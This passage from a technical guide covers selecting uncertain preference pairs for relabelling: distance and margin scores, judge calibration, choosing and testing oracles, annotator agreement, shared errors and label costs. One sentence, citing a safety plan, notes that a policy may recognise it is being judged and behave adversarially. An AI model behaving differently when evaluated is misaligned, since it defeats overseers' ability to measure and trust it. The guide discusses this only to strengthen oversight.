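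2. **Random features.** The pair's features are φ = √(2/D) × cos(Wh + b), where W and b contain random numbers that never change and D is 4,096. The dot product of two pairs' features is close to 1 if their hidden states nearly coincide and close to 0 if they lie far apart.
3. **Logit.** A list of trained weights β turns the features into the verdict, g = φ'β, where the prime means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and summed.
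4. **Posterior covariance.** After training, one more pass over the data builds the matrix Σ⁻¹ = τI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)φᵢφᵢ', where I is the identity matrix, τ = 0.001 and pᵢ is the judge's probability on training pair i. Each training pair reduces the uncertainty in the direction of its own features. Inverting the matrix gives the covariance Σ.
5. **Score.** For a new pair, u = √(1 + λφ'Σφ), with λ = 10.

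Suppose 50 training pairs have exactly the same features as a new pair, each with a probability of about 0.72, and the other training pairs have nothing in common with it. Each of the 50 adds about 0.2 to the matrix in that direction, so φ'Σφ is about 1/10 and u is 1.41. With 100 such pairs u falls to 1.22, and with none it rises to 100. No pair on RewardBench was that isolated. None scored above 10, about 2% scored above 1.45 and 42.5% scored above 1.30.

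Xu and colleagues use u for selection and also divide the logit by it, which makes the judge's probabilities less extreme on unfamiliar pairs. The extra layer lowered accuracy by less than a point on each of two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. The judge still runs once for each pair, or twice if the developer averages over both orders, as Xu and colleagues do in their tests. The covariance matrix has about 17 million entries, which is small compared with an 8-billion-parameter model. The main drawback is that the developer has to train the judge with the new layer, so the method can't be added to a commercial model.

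The judge's accuracy fell as u rose on both benchmarks, and u was higher on the benchmarks than on the judge's training and validation data. A distance score should produce both results. But Xu and colleagues compared their selections only with random ones, so their results don't show that u finds errors better than the margin does.

A distance score will miss errors on familiar data, such as those caused by a bias towards length, and it will select some unfamiliar pairs that are easy to judge. Also, u does not measure distance alone, because the factor p(1 − p) gives a tied training pair about 25 times the weight of one that the judge predicts with 99% confidence. A region full of easy training pairs can therefore still look poorly covered.

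### When margin and distance disagree

Suppose a developer has four pairs and can get oracle labels for only two of them. The judge was trained mostly on everyday conversation. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Pair | Judge's logit | Judge's probability | Distance score u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two good packing lists for a weekend trip | 0.1 | 0.52 | 1.15 |
| A polite and a rude reply to a complaint | 2.5 | 0.92 | 1.10 |
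| Two sorting programs, the longer one with a bug | 2.2 | 0.90 | 1.45 |
| Two database queries, one of which drops rows | 0.3 | 0.57 | 1.42 |

Ranking by margin and ranking by distance both send the database queries to the oracle, but ranking by margin also sends the packing lists, while ranking by distance also sends the sorting programs. The judge's confident verdict on the sorting programs may be based only on their length.

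If readers split evenly on the packing lists, the oracle's label is no more likely than the judge's to match a given reader. If the judge is right half the time on code and the oracle is right 95% of the time, the two labels chosen by margin correct 0.45 errors on average, all from the database queries, while the two chosen by distance correct 0.90.

Near ties can therefore waste the budget in two ways. The oracle adds little accuracy when the uncertainty is aleatoric, and a wrong label does less harm when both responses are about equally good. Afzali and colleagues report a result that fits this account. Policies trained on the 30% of pairs where their small judges were most confident were better than policies trained on human labels for every pair, including near ties. This isn't conclusive, because a reward model did the scoring and each result comes from a single run.

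Lou and colleagues treat both kinds of uncertainty as a reason to discard a pair, which is sensible because either kind makes the reward unreliable. But relabelling can fix only one of them. Small margins are still worth investigating when they come from unfamiliar data, like the database queries in the example.

One way to find out which kind of near tie a developer has is to collect two independent oracle labels for each of a few dozen. If two people, or two different strong models, often disagree on these pairs, buying one label for each remaining near tie is poor value. Comparing the judge with a single oracle label can't distinguish the two kinds, because a bad judge and pairs with no clear winner would both produce frequent disagreement. It also helps to let the oracle declare a tie. Xu and colleagues do this and treat a tie as a reward difference of zero, so the policy isn't trained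 on an arbitrary winner.

### Comparisons on reward benchmarks

*RewardUQ* is the broadest comparison. It tested four methods on RewardBench: an ensemble of small output layers, an ensemble of low-rank adapters, Monte Carlo dropout on a model trained with DPO, and a Bayesian linear layer. The last is related to the Gaussian process. If z is the hidden state for one response, the response's uncertainty is √(z'H⁻¹z). The matrix H is the sum of (z₁ − z₂)(z₁ − z₂)' over the training pairs, plus a small constant on the diagonal, where z₁ and z₂ are the hidden states for the two responses in a pair.

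Of the four methods, the Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of output layers beat it after training on UltraFeedback's roughly 62,000 pairs. The starting model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian layer and the small output layers both rely on a fixed hidden state, and they did much better when it came from a reward model than from a general language model. Developers who plan to use a distance score should probably also be careful about which model the hidden state comes from.

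These results are only an indirect guide to selection. *RewardUQ* ranks methods by a combined measure that rewards confident correct verdicts and penalises confident wrong ones, so a more accurate judge can score better without being better at identifying which of its verdicts are likely to be wrong. The Bayesian layer scores each response separately. Any part of the hidden state that depends only on the prompt cancels from every z₁ − z₂ in H, so training data cannot reduce the uncertainty in that direction. Using z₁ − z₂ instead of z in the score would remove this part.

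*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found similar inconsistency on three preference datasets. Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and two methods that estimate intervals generally picked out more reliable predictions than random selection, but their ranking changed with the dataset and the measure. The paper's own method did best on all three datasets. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) combined prediction entropy with variance across an ensemble to choose training examples for a model that grades individual steps of a solution. The two scores were complementary, plausibly because they respond to different kinds of uncertainty.

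None of these studies compares margin, energy and distance on the same preference pairs. A developer can compare them by computing each score's AUROC on the audit sample, which already has oracle labels. With 400 pairs and 100 judge errors, an AUROC near 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.06, so the sample is large enough to reject a useless score but too small to choose between two good ones.

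### Calibrating the judge's confidence

Ranking the pairs is enough when the developer has a fixed number of oracle labels to spend. A developer who wants to accept every verdict that is at least 90% likely to be right also needs calibrated confidence scores, meaning that verdicts given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), calls for the judge's uncertainty to be well calibrated against the most reliable oversight available, including on out-of-distribution inputs, because a judge will often be weaker and cheaper than the system it oversees and has to seek further guidance when it needs it. Here, this means that the judge's confidence should match its chance of agreeing with the best available oracle.

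Training gives a reward model some calibration. The logarithmic loss in the Bradley–Terry model is a proper scoring rule, so a model minimises its expected loss by predicting the true probability. With enough data, its probabilities should match the labels on pairs like those it learned from, though not on new kinds of pair. A prompted language model often lacks even this calibration, because its developers trained it for general use and not to predict how often its verdicts agree with an oracle. Another difficulty raised in the plan is that a policy may recognise that it is being judged and behave adversarially. Most methods for estimating uncertainty assume that the inputs don't change in response to being judged.

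In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) measured the size of the problem for judges that write out their reasoning. Their measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of verdicts with similar confidence, weighted by bin size. The table gives this error in percentage points for Llama-70B. The first two columns cover two parts of the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, one with known answers and one with human preferences.

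| Source of confidence | Known answers | Human preferences | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 13.1 | 12.1 | 14.5 | 4.5 |
| Majority of ten verdicts | 20.2 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear probe | 2.5 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 6.7 |

The linear probe is a small model trained on the judge's hidden state to predict whether the verdict is right. It needs labelled pairs for training, but only one run of the judge, compared with ten for the majority method. Radharapu and colleagues trained it on pairs from the first two columns, so JudgeBench and RewardBench test it on new data. It did best on JudgeBench, but its confidence was too low on RewardBench, where the judges were more accurate and overconfidence did less damage. For Llama-8B, the error on RewardBench was 14.5 points with the probe and 3.8 with verbalized confidence. The shift that affects the judge can therefore affect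 a probe too.

A well-calibrated confidence score can still be useless for choosing which pairs to label. A judge that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every pair is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't rank them. Badshah and colleagues found something close to this in their tests, where verbalized confidence had a lower calibration error than their swap-based score in seven of twelve cases, although its AUROC was about 0.5. Dividing a pairwise judge's logits by a constant can also repair its calibration without changing the order of the pairs.

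Badshah and colleagues also show how to set a threshold without trusting the judge's stated probabilities. Accepting verdicts at a nominal confidence of 90% gave error rates of 18–25% on MT-Bench. Their method takes a random sample with reference labels and finds the loosest threshold at which

errors among accepted pairs ≤ α × (number of accepted pairs) − 1,

where α is the error rate that the developer will tolerate. With α = 10%, a threshold that accepts 200 sample pairs may include at most 19 errors. The observed error rates came out just under 10%, but the weakest judge could label only 25% of MT-Bench pairs at that standard and the strongest 54%. A developer who wanted the same standard would have to send the rest to the oracle.

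The guarantee holds on average over random samples, and only if the new pairs come from the same distribution as the labelled sample. Each policy update weakens that assumption, so a developer who relies on the threshold during training has to recompute it every time they repeat the audit.

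## Choosing the oracle: a stronger model, people, or a known answer

A selection score picks pairs that are hard for the judge, and many of them may be hard for the oracle too. An oracle is worth using only if it is more accurate than the judge on those pairs.

### The test an oracle has to pass

Relabelling changes a label only when the oracle and the judge disagree. Leaving ties aside, exactly one of them is then right. A developer can therefore test an oracle by running it and the judge on a random sample of the selected pairs and asking a trusted labeller, such as an expert, to settle only the disagreements. If the oracle is right on b of them and the judge on c, in a sample of n pairs, then

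gain in label accuracy = (b − c) / n,

95% margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose the oracle and the judge disagree on 60 of 200 pairs, and the expert sides with the oracle on 42 and with the judge on 18. The oracle's gain over the judge is 12 points, plus or minus about 7, so this oracle passes. The expert has to label only the 60 disputed pairs.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading an oracle's average accuracy can be. The paper introduces a benchmark of paired trajectories, which are records of an AI agent's messages, its calls to tools such as search engines, and the tools' outputs. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which a small reward model and GPT-5, a much larger general model from 2025, each agreed with the benchmark's labels.

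| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | InternLM2-7B-Reward | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing unsafe requests | 51 | 54.9 | 84.8 |
| No suitable tool available | 275 | 62.9 | 69.7 |
| Recovering from errors | 361 | 67.1 | 69.4 |
| Single-turn planning, easy | 144 | 79.9 | 83.9 |
| Single-turn planning, hard | 158 | 74.0 | 62.2 |
| Multi-turn planning, easy | 109 | 63.8 | 64.0 |
| Multi-turn planning, hard | 73 | 66.2 | 45.8 |
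| Average of the seven rows | | 67.0 | 68.5 |

On average, GPT-5 is 1.5 points better. If it relabelled 1,000 pairs about unsafe requests, it would remove about 300 errors, but on 1,000 hard multi-turn planning pairs it would add about 200. The two extreme rows are small, but each difference is larger than its margin of error of 16 or 17 points.

The sample also has to resemble the pairs that will come up in training. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) trained policies on LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. Yu added the requirement that it finish on the left half, and a Gemini model supplied the labels by ranking text descriptions of the flights. Before training, Gemini preferred the left-hand landing in 98% of left-versus-right pairs, yet in all five runs the final policy crashed every time.

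Early in training, nearly every comparison is between two crashes, and the pre-training test had not covered such pairs. The descriptions also left out speed and leg contact, so the model couldn't tell a near-landing from a high-speed impact. Adding these details raised its accuracy on clearly different crashes from 74% to 78%, but its accuracy on nearly equal crashes stayed close to chance, at 53%.

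### The main options

The table compares six kinds of oracle. Speeds and costs are rough, and they depend on the length and difficulty of the pairs.

| Oracle | Speed and cost | Typical errors | Pairs it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | Seconds to minutes; cheap compared with people | Favouring length, visible effort or a familiar style | Pairs where careful reading reveals the error |
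| Panel of models with escalation | Several model calls per pair, plus some human time | Errors that all the models share | Complex pairs with a written rubric |
| Crowd workers | Hours to days; cost rises with each repeated vote | Carelessness, gaps in knowledge, attraction to style | Tone, helpfulness and everyday questions |
| Experts | Days or longer; the most expensive per label | Mistakes outside their speciality, professional habits | Medicine, law and other specialist subjects |
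| People assisted by a model | Faster than unaided people on long pairs | Accepting the model's mistakes | Errors that are hard to find but easy to confirm |
| Check against a known answer | Usually seconds; almost free once written | Incomplete tests, right answers reached by bad reasoning | Mathematics, code and strict formatting rules |

### Stronger models

DeepSeek-R1 is a common choice of oracle because it is a reasoning model, which writes out a long analysis before its verdict, but extra reasoning doesn't improve every kind of label. Wang and colleagues compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The reasoning version was 13 points more accurate on unsafe requests, but 11 points less accurate on hard single-turn planning and slightly less accurate on average.

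Model judges also made characteristic mistakes on these trajectories. They rewarded agents for calling tools they didn't need and for retrying a failed call without changing anything. When a user changed a request midway, weak judges often gave credit for completing the original plan. In long conversations, a series of helpful turns could lead a judge to overlook an unsafe one at the end.

Accuracy also depended on input length, staying fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but falling sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Pairwise judges dropped the most, probably because they have to read both trajectories at once. However, the results by number of turns showed the opposite pattern, with model judges averaging 66% beyond 30 turns and reward models 52%. A developer with long pairs should test the oracle on them.

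The benchmark by Frick and colleagues offers an older example from programming. Claude 3.5, a leading general model in 2024, picked the correct response in 86% of mathematics pairs but only 54% of programming pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 68% on mathematics and 74% on programming. With a different prompt template, Claude's accuracy on mathematics fell to 63%, so a developer who changes either the model or the prompt needs to repeat the test.

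Asking for a comparison usually works better than asking for two separate scores. In a separate LunarLander experiment without any training, Yu gave two Gemini models 2,046 descriptions of flights and checked their preferences against the simulation's own reward. When the models scored each description from 0 to 10, the weaker one was 57% accurate and the stronger one 55%, counting ties as half right. When they ranked the descriptions instead, their accuracies were 64% and 66%. The stronger model did worse at scoring because it gave so many descriptions a 0 or a 9 that half of the pairs tied.

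### Specialized and general labellers

A smaller model trained specifically to compare responses can be a better oracle than a larger general one. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, trained a 32-billion-parameter judge in two stages. In the first, GPT-4o judged pairs with known preferences and explained its verdicts, and the new judge learned to imitate those that were correct in both response orders. In the second, the new judge generated several verdicts on each pair that GPT-4o had judged wrongly or inconsistently, and they used DPO to train it to prefer the correct ones.

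The finished judge agreed with 92.7% of the labels on RewardBench, compared with 86.7% for GPT-4o. The gap was half a point on ordinary chat and 12 points on reasoning, as one would hope from a judge whose training focused on the general model's failures.

They then compared the two as labellers for training a policy. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and the labeller ran a knockout tournament to pick two winners and two losers for DPO. The table gives the policy's scores on AlignBench, a Chinese-language benchmark on which GPT-4o graded the responses out of 10.

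| Labels used for DPO | Average | Language | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 7.20 | 7.61 | 7.41 |
| GPT-4o | 7.40 | 7.95 | 7.68 |
| Specialized 32B judge | 7.60 | 7.97 | 7.79 |

The specialized judge's average lead of 0.20 is probably overstated, because its lead is only 0.02 on language and 0.11 on reasoning. All three reported averages are also lower than both the language and reasoning scores, which is impossible if they are averages of the two. Yu and colleagues tested only one internal policy and gave no margins of error. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a specialized 32B judge can match GPT-4o as a labeller, but only weak evidence that it is better.

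A related method turns two general models into a labeller without training either. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, score a response by

log[π_strong(response) / π_weak(response)],

where π_strong and π_weak are the probabilities that a better-aligned and a less-aligned model give to it. Across 221 combinations of models, labels were more accurate when the two models differed more in alignment, as measured by their scores on a chat benchmark. With almost no difference, accuracy was close to 50%. One of Meta's instruction-tuned models was an exception, with a strong chat score but worse labels than that score would predict. The explanation offered is that its chat score came from more intensive fine-tuning on example answers and not from closer alignment with human preferences. Again, general performance was an imperfect guide to labelling.

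### A panel with escalation

In a panel, several models judge each pair, and the pairs they disagree on get more effort. If three models are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they always make the same errors.

Wang and colleagues used a panel to label their trajectory benchmark:

1. **Score.** Three judges score each trajectory from 1 to 5 using a rubric for that kind of task, and flag serious faults. In planning tasks, for instance, any invented tool result means a score of 1.
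2. **Combine.** The median becomes the trajectory's score, and a majority vote decides each flag.
3. **Review.** A second review follows if the scores differ by at least 2 points, if the judges disagree about a critical fault, or if two candidate trajectories tie.
4. **Discard.** Cases that remain ambiguous after the review leave the dataset.
5. **Pair.** A high-scoring trajectory becomes the preferred one, and a lower-scoring trajectory for the same task becomes the rejected one. Some pairs differ by only 1 point, which makes them hard.
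6. **Compare.** A separate model pass compares the two trajectories directly, and the pair stays only if this verdict agrees with the scores.
7. **Audit.** Two people independently choose the better trajectory in a sample of pairs, and a senior annotator settles their disagreements.

Scores of 3, 4 and 4 and scores of 2, 4 and 4 both have a median of 4, but only the second set would trigger a review. The direct comparison in step 6 is a useful safeguard because the Gemini models were much worse at scoring than at ranking.

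With 8 trajectories for a task and 4 pairs made from them, scoring each trajectory three times takes 24 model calls, and comparing each pair directly once takes another 4. The total is 7 calls per finished pair before any reviews.

The design misses mistakes that all three judges share, because their scores agree and nothing triggers a review. The list of models names only two judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, so two of the three scores may have come from the same model. That would make shared mistakes more likely. To find them, the human audit has to include pairs on which the panel was unanimous.

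Discarding ambiguous cases makes sense for a benchmark but needs care in relabelling. If a pair the panel discards goes back into training with the judge's label, the panel's review has not changed the training data for that pair. The developer should drop the pair or record a tie. They should also count the discards, because 95% accuracy on the half of the pairs an oracle keeps gives no information about the other half.

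### Known answers and scripted checks

A check against a known answer runs unit tests on a program, compares a final number with the solution, or verifies that a response follows a rule such as a word limit. A confident style can't affect the result. Frick and colleagues used such checks instead of labels from models or experts because those labels might introduce bias.

The check produces a preference only when one response passes and the other fails. If the policy gets a problem right with probability p, this happens in a fraction 2p(1 − p) of random pairs, which is 50% when p is 0.5 but only 18% when p is 0.9 or 0.1. The remaining pairs need another oracle or must be left unlabelled.

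A response can also pass by accident, as when it reaches the right option in a multiple-choice question through nonsensical reasoning. Frick and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding most questions that a model answered correctly less than 10% of the time. Unit tests have a similar weakness, since a program that crashes on an empty input will pass if no test includes one.

A scripted check may also measure something slightly different from what its designers want. In the LunarLander ranking experiment, both Gemini models were essentially perfect when one of the two flights ended in a crash. When one lander had come to rest and the other had run out of time, the models agreed with the simulation's reward only 62–66% of the time. But in 76% of those timeouts, the lander was already standing on both legs at zero velocity. The simulation gave no landing bonus because the engines were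 still firing slightly, but the instructions had asked only for the lander to come to rest on the pad.

Yu concludes that much of the apparent inaccuracy came from this mismatch. A developer who had used the reward as the oracle would have changed many labels that were reasonable under the stated goal. Reading a few dozen disagreements is an easy way to discover such a mismatch before relabelling thousands of pairs.

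### Crowd workers, experts and assisted people

People are most useful when a pair has no checkable answer. Frick and colleagues' human preference set has 16,038 votes from 6,120 people, on prompts in more than 121 languages. That breadth helps measure what users generally prefer, but a single vote on a pair is still noisy. If each voter is right 70% of the time and errs independently, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three voters and 84% with five. Extra votes don't help when most voters believe the same confidently stated falsehood, so technical pairs need experts.

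A model can help either group work faster. Wang and colleagues' planning rubric requires the judge to list the numbers of the messages that support its findings. Their hardest planning trajectories average 21 turns, but a person checking whether the agent invented a figure may need to read only the claim and the tool's output. People may accept the model's verdict too readily. Hiding the verdict on a random subset of pairs would show whether it changes their accuracy.

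The audit of this benchmark also gives recent figures for annotator agreement. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For a choice between two trajectories in random order, chance agreement is about 50%.

| Kind of pair | Pairs audited | κ | Approximate raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing unsafe requests | 51 | 0.86 | 93% |
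| No suitable tool available | 80 | 0.81 | 91% |
| Recovering from errors | 80 | 0.75 | 88% |
| Planning | 80 | 0.71 | 86% |

If the annotators make independent errors at the same rate, each is right with probability (1 + √κ)/2, which is 92% for planning and 96% for unsafe requests. With samples this small, each κ has a margin of error of roughly 0.15, so the ranking of the four kinds is uncertain.

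Agreement will probably be lower on pairs selected for relabelling, because the panel had already discarded ambiguous cases, whereas selecting pairs by score tends to pick them out. The κ values measure agreement among the annotators, not with the panel, so they show that people can apply the rubrics consistently but not how accurate the panel's labels are.

### What a human label stands for

Disagreement between annotators is an error in some tasks and useful information in others. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that a human label can play.

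Under **extension**, annotators apply the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge, and the designers can overrule any label they consider wrong. OpenAI's researchers took this approach in 2022. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators.

When labels serve as **evidence**, annotators tell the designers something the designers don't already know, either a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's views, such as whether it finds a phrase offensive. Overruling these labels merely because they are surprising would defeat the purpose of collecting them.

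Under **authority**, the labels count because of who gave them. A randomly chosen, representative group acts as a small legislature, and its decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees. A single annotator has no such standing, and the group has it only if the developer has agreed to give it this role.

The examples are Coyne's, but Coyne doesn't say when a model may replace a person. The last column gives an answer suggested by the distinction.

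| The label is | Example | How to check the labels | When a model could replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extension of the designers' preferences | Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Compare with the designers' own labels | When it matches the designers better than annotators do |
| Evidence of a fact | Is this medication dosage correct? | Compare with known answers, or measure agreement among experts | When it is more accurate |
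| Evidence of a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat certain song lyrics? | Compare with the spread of views in a representative sample | When it predicts that spread, including minority views |
| An exercise of authority | Should the model say who won a disputed election, or decline? | Check that the selection of people was fair | Accuracy alone is not enough |

In the first two roles, a model can replace a person if it is accurate enough, which the test on disagreements can show. When the person's role is to represent a community's views, the target is the percentage of people who prefer each response. If 60% prefer response A, an oracle that always labels A the winner matches the majority every time but leaves out the preference of the other 40%. When the person's role is to decide with authority, a model that predicts every vote perfectly still hasn't been given the right to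 decide.

As a compromise, a representative group could write general principles and a model could apply them to individual pairs. Coyne describes this version of AI feedback as extending the group's judgments instead of the designers'. The group controls the standard, but the labels still depend on how the model interprets the principles.

A single pair can involve more than one role. For the two ibuprofen answers, a pharmacist or a well-tested model could answer the factual question of whether the drug is safe with blood-pressure tablets. The length of the reply is a matter of style, which the designers can reasonably decide. Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities, each with suitable annotators and instructions.

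Relabelling can also mix the roles by accident. Suppose the judge learned from a representative public vote, and the oracle is a model following company policy. Relabelling the uncertain pairs then applies the company's standard to them and leaves the public's on the rest. The trained policy learns from both standards, and the selection score determines which one applies to each pair.

### Simulated oracles and real people

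Simulated oracles, such as scripted rewards and gold reward models, make experiments easy to repeat, but their labels can differ from human ones. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) lists three such differences for its own simulated labels. A simulation can give exact scores, while people find comparisons easier. It can also label every item, which people don't do, and it makes no mistakes unless the researchers add them.

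The way researchers add labelling mistakes can change how much those mistakes appear to hurt training. Yu flipped about 25% of the simulated labels on LunarLander in different ways. The basic method reached an average return of 262 with correct labels, 70 when labels were flipped at random regardless of how clear the comparison was, and 258 when the flips were concentrated on nearly equal pairs. Real labellers tend to make more mistakes near ties, so purely random flips can overstate the harm. Adding a critic, a second network that estimates how good each situation is, protected the policy against both kinds of error.

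A simulated oracle can also make a method look much better than it would be with a real labeller. On the version of LunarLander with the left-hand requirement, policies trained on simulated comparisons landed in 92% of episodes, compared with 27% for policies trained on the Gemini model's labels with the improved descriptions. The Gemini-trained policies finished on the left in 99% of the episodes that didn't end in a crash. During training, Gemini's labels matched the simulated oracle's only 60–69% of the time. This was a pilot with five runs, and the results varied widely between them.

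### Shared errors and preference leakage

An oracle related to the judge may repeat its mistakes. Suppose the judge is wrong on 30% of the selected pairs and the oracle on 20%.

| Per 100 pairs | Independent errors | Oracle wrong only where the judge is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 24 | 10 |
| Errors introduced | 14 | 0 |
| Net errors removed | 10 | 10 |
| Pairs on which the two agree | 62 | 90 |
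| Share of those that are wrong | 10% | 22% |

The net gain is the same in both cases, but in the second, more than a fifth of the agreed labels are wrong. Frequent agreement therefore doesn't show that the labels are accurate. Shared errors also tend to point in the same direction, and a policy can learn a consistent bias more easily than scattered mistakes.

The oracle may also be related to the policy. Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own responses more than their quality justifies. Preference leakage is broader and occurs when an evaluator favours responses from a related model. The evaluator and the related model may be the same, belong to the same family, or be linked because one learned from the other's outputs. Even when the policy wrote both responses in a pair, an oracle may favour the one closer to its own style.

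Keeping the models separate is hard. Wang and colleagues used different models to generate trajectories and to judge them, to reduce leakage. But one judge was GPT-5.1, while GPT-5 and another OpenAI model produced some of the trajectories. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on unsafe requests, and Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate where no suitable tool was available. Both are related to the models that produced the labels. Shared preferences may have helped them, but can't fully explain the results, because both scored below 50% on hard multi-turn planning.

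The roles overlap even more in the AlignBench experiment, where GPT-4o generated training material for the specialized judge, was compared with it as a labeller, and graded the policies trained on both sets of labels. GPT-4o's preferences could have favoured either labeller.

A second, unrelated oracle can reveal these problems by labelling a small sample. The developer draws perhaps 200 pairs at random from those the first oracle labelled, including pairs where it agreed with the judge. The second oracle, which can be people, a known-answer check or a model from another developer, labels them without access to the earlier verdicts. If it rejects many of the labels on which the first oracle and the judge agreed, someone should read those pairs and look for a common cause, such as length.

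To test for self-preference, the developer needs pairs in which only one response comes from the oracle's model family. Suppose that in 200 such pairs the oracle prefers its own family's response 62% of the time, and people prefer it 50% of the time. The 12-point difference is the warning sign, because the 62% alone could mean that the family's responses are better. If the oracle and people disagreed on 60 pairs, and the oracle favoured its own family in 42 of them, the earlier formula gives the same margin of about 7 points.

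## What oracle labels cost and what they improve

An oracle can be more accurate than the judge and still be poor value, because the developer pays for every pair it labels, and many of those labels only confirm what the judge already got right.

### The price of a net correction

Suppose N pairs need labels, the judge costs c_J per pair and the oracle costs c_O. The judge runs on every pair, because the selection score depends on its output. If a share q of the pairs then goes to the oracle,

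total cost = N(c_J + q c_O).

Let a_J and a_O be the label accuracies of the judge and the oracle on the routed pairs, meaning the ones sent to the oracle. Labels on the other pairs stay the same, so

gain over judge-only labelling = q(a_O − a_J).

The oracle adds N q c_O to the bill and removes a net N q(a_O − a_J) errors. Dividing one by the other gives

cost per net correction = c_O / (a_O − a_J).

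If the oracle fixes 30 labels in every 100 and makes 10 correct ones wrong, the developer pays for 100 labels to get 20 net corrections, or five labels for each net correction. This ratio doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so a developer can estimate it from a small sample before placing a large order.

### An invented example with 100,000 pairs

A developer has 100,000 pairs, and a selection score flags 20,000 of them. The judge is right on 62% of the flagged pairs and 85% of the rest. The oracle is right on 82% of the flagged pairs and 90% of the rest. Each oracle label costs $0.076. The accuracies are invented and assume a perfect reference.

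| Pairs sent to the oracle | Accuracy of all 100,000 labels | Oracle bill | Cost per net correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (judge-only) | 80.4% | $0 | |
| 20,000 at random | 82.0% | $1,520 | $0.95 |
| The 20,000 flagged | 84.4% | $1,520 | $0.38 |
| All 100,000 | 88.4% | $7,600 | $0.95 |

Relabelling the flagged pairs gains 4 points, compared with 1.6 points for spending the same money on relabelling 20,000 random pairs. The selection score therefore accounts for more than half of the improvement.

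Relabelling every pair costs an average of $0.95 per net correction, but corrections cost much less among the flagged pairs. Relabelling those pairs costs $1,520 and yields 4,000 net corrections, at $0.38 each. Relabelling the other 80,000 pairs costs $6,080 and also yields 4,000, at $1.52 each.

Over the whole dataset, the oracle is only 8 points better than the judge. Using that figure in the formula gives an expected gain of 1.6 points from relabelling the flagged pairs, less than half the true gain.

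### Where the oracle's price comes from

The $0.076 assumes that each verdict uses 2,000 input tokens, for the instructions, the prompt and both responses, and 1,500 output tokens, for the reasoning and the verdict. The oracle labels every pair in both response orders. Claude Opus 5.5, a large general model from Anthropic, cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens at its launch, as reported by Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. So

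c_O = 2 × (2,000 × $4 + 1,500 × $20) / 1,000,000 = $0.076.

The next table applies the same token counts to other models. The Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* page as of late 2026, which still listed Opus 5.5 at its launch price. The price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance*.

| Model | Input and output price per million tokens | Cost per pair | Cost of 20,000 pairs |
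|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 and $0.50 | $0.0019 | $38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 and $10 | $0.038 | $760 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 and $20 | $0.076 | $1,520 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40 | $0.152 | $3,040 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 and $50 | $0.190 | $3,800 |

Anthropic also halves its prices for batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer. That lowers the cost of Opus 5.5 to $0.038 per pair, or $0.19 per net correction on the flagged pairs.

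The 1,500 output tokens per verdict is the least certain figure here. Output makes up 79% of the cost, and providers normally charge for a model's reasoning as output. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that developers can adjust how much effort Opus 5.5 puts into reasoning but can't switch the reasoning off. If verdicts averaged 5,000 output tokens, a pair would cost $0.216 and a net correction $1.08. Labelling a hundred typical pairs and checking the bill would be an easy way to measure the actual cost.

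Labels haven't become cheaper, even though token prices have fallen a great deal, because verdicts now use more tokens. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that it cost $0.06 for GPT-4 to compare two summaries of a Reddit post in both orders. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, so each of the two verdicts used at most about 1,000 tokens, compared with the 3,500 assumed here.

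A cheap oracle can also look like better value than it is. Suppose a model costs half as much as the oracle in the example and is right on 78% of the flagged pairs. It costs $0.24 per net correction, compared with $0.38 for the better oracle. But it leaves 800 errors that the better oracle would have removed for another $760, or $0.95 each. Whether the better oracle is worth buying depends on that $0.95, which the two averages don't show.

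### What human comparisons cost

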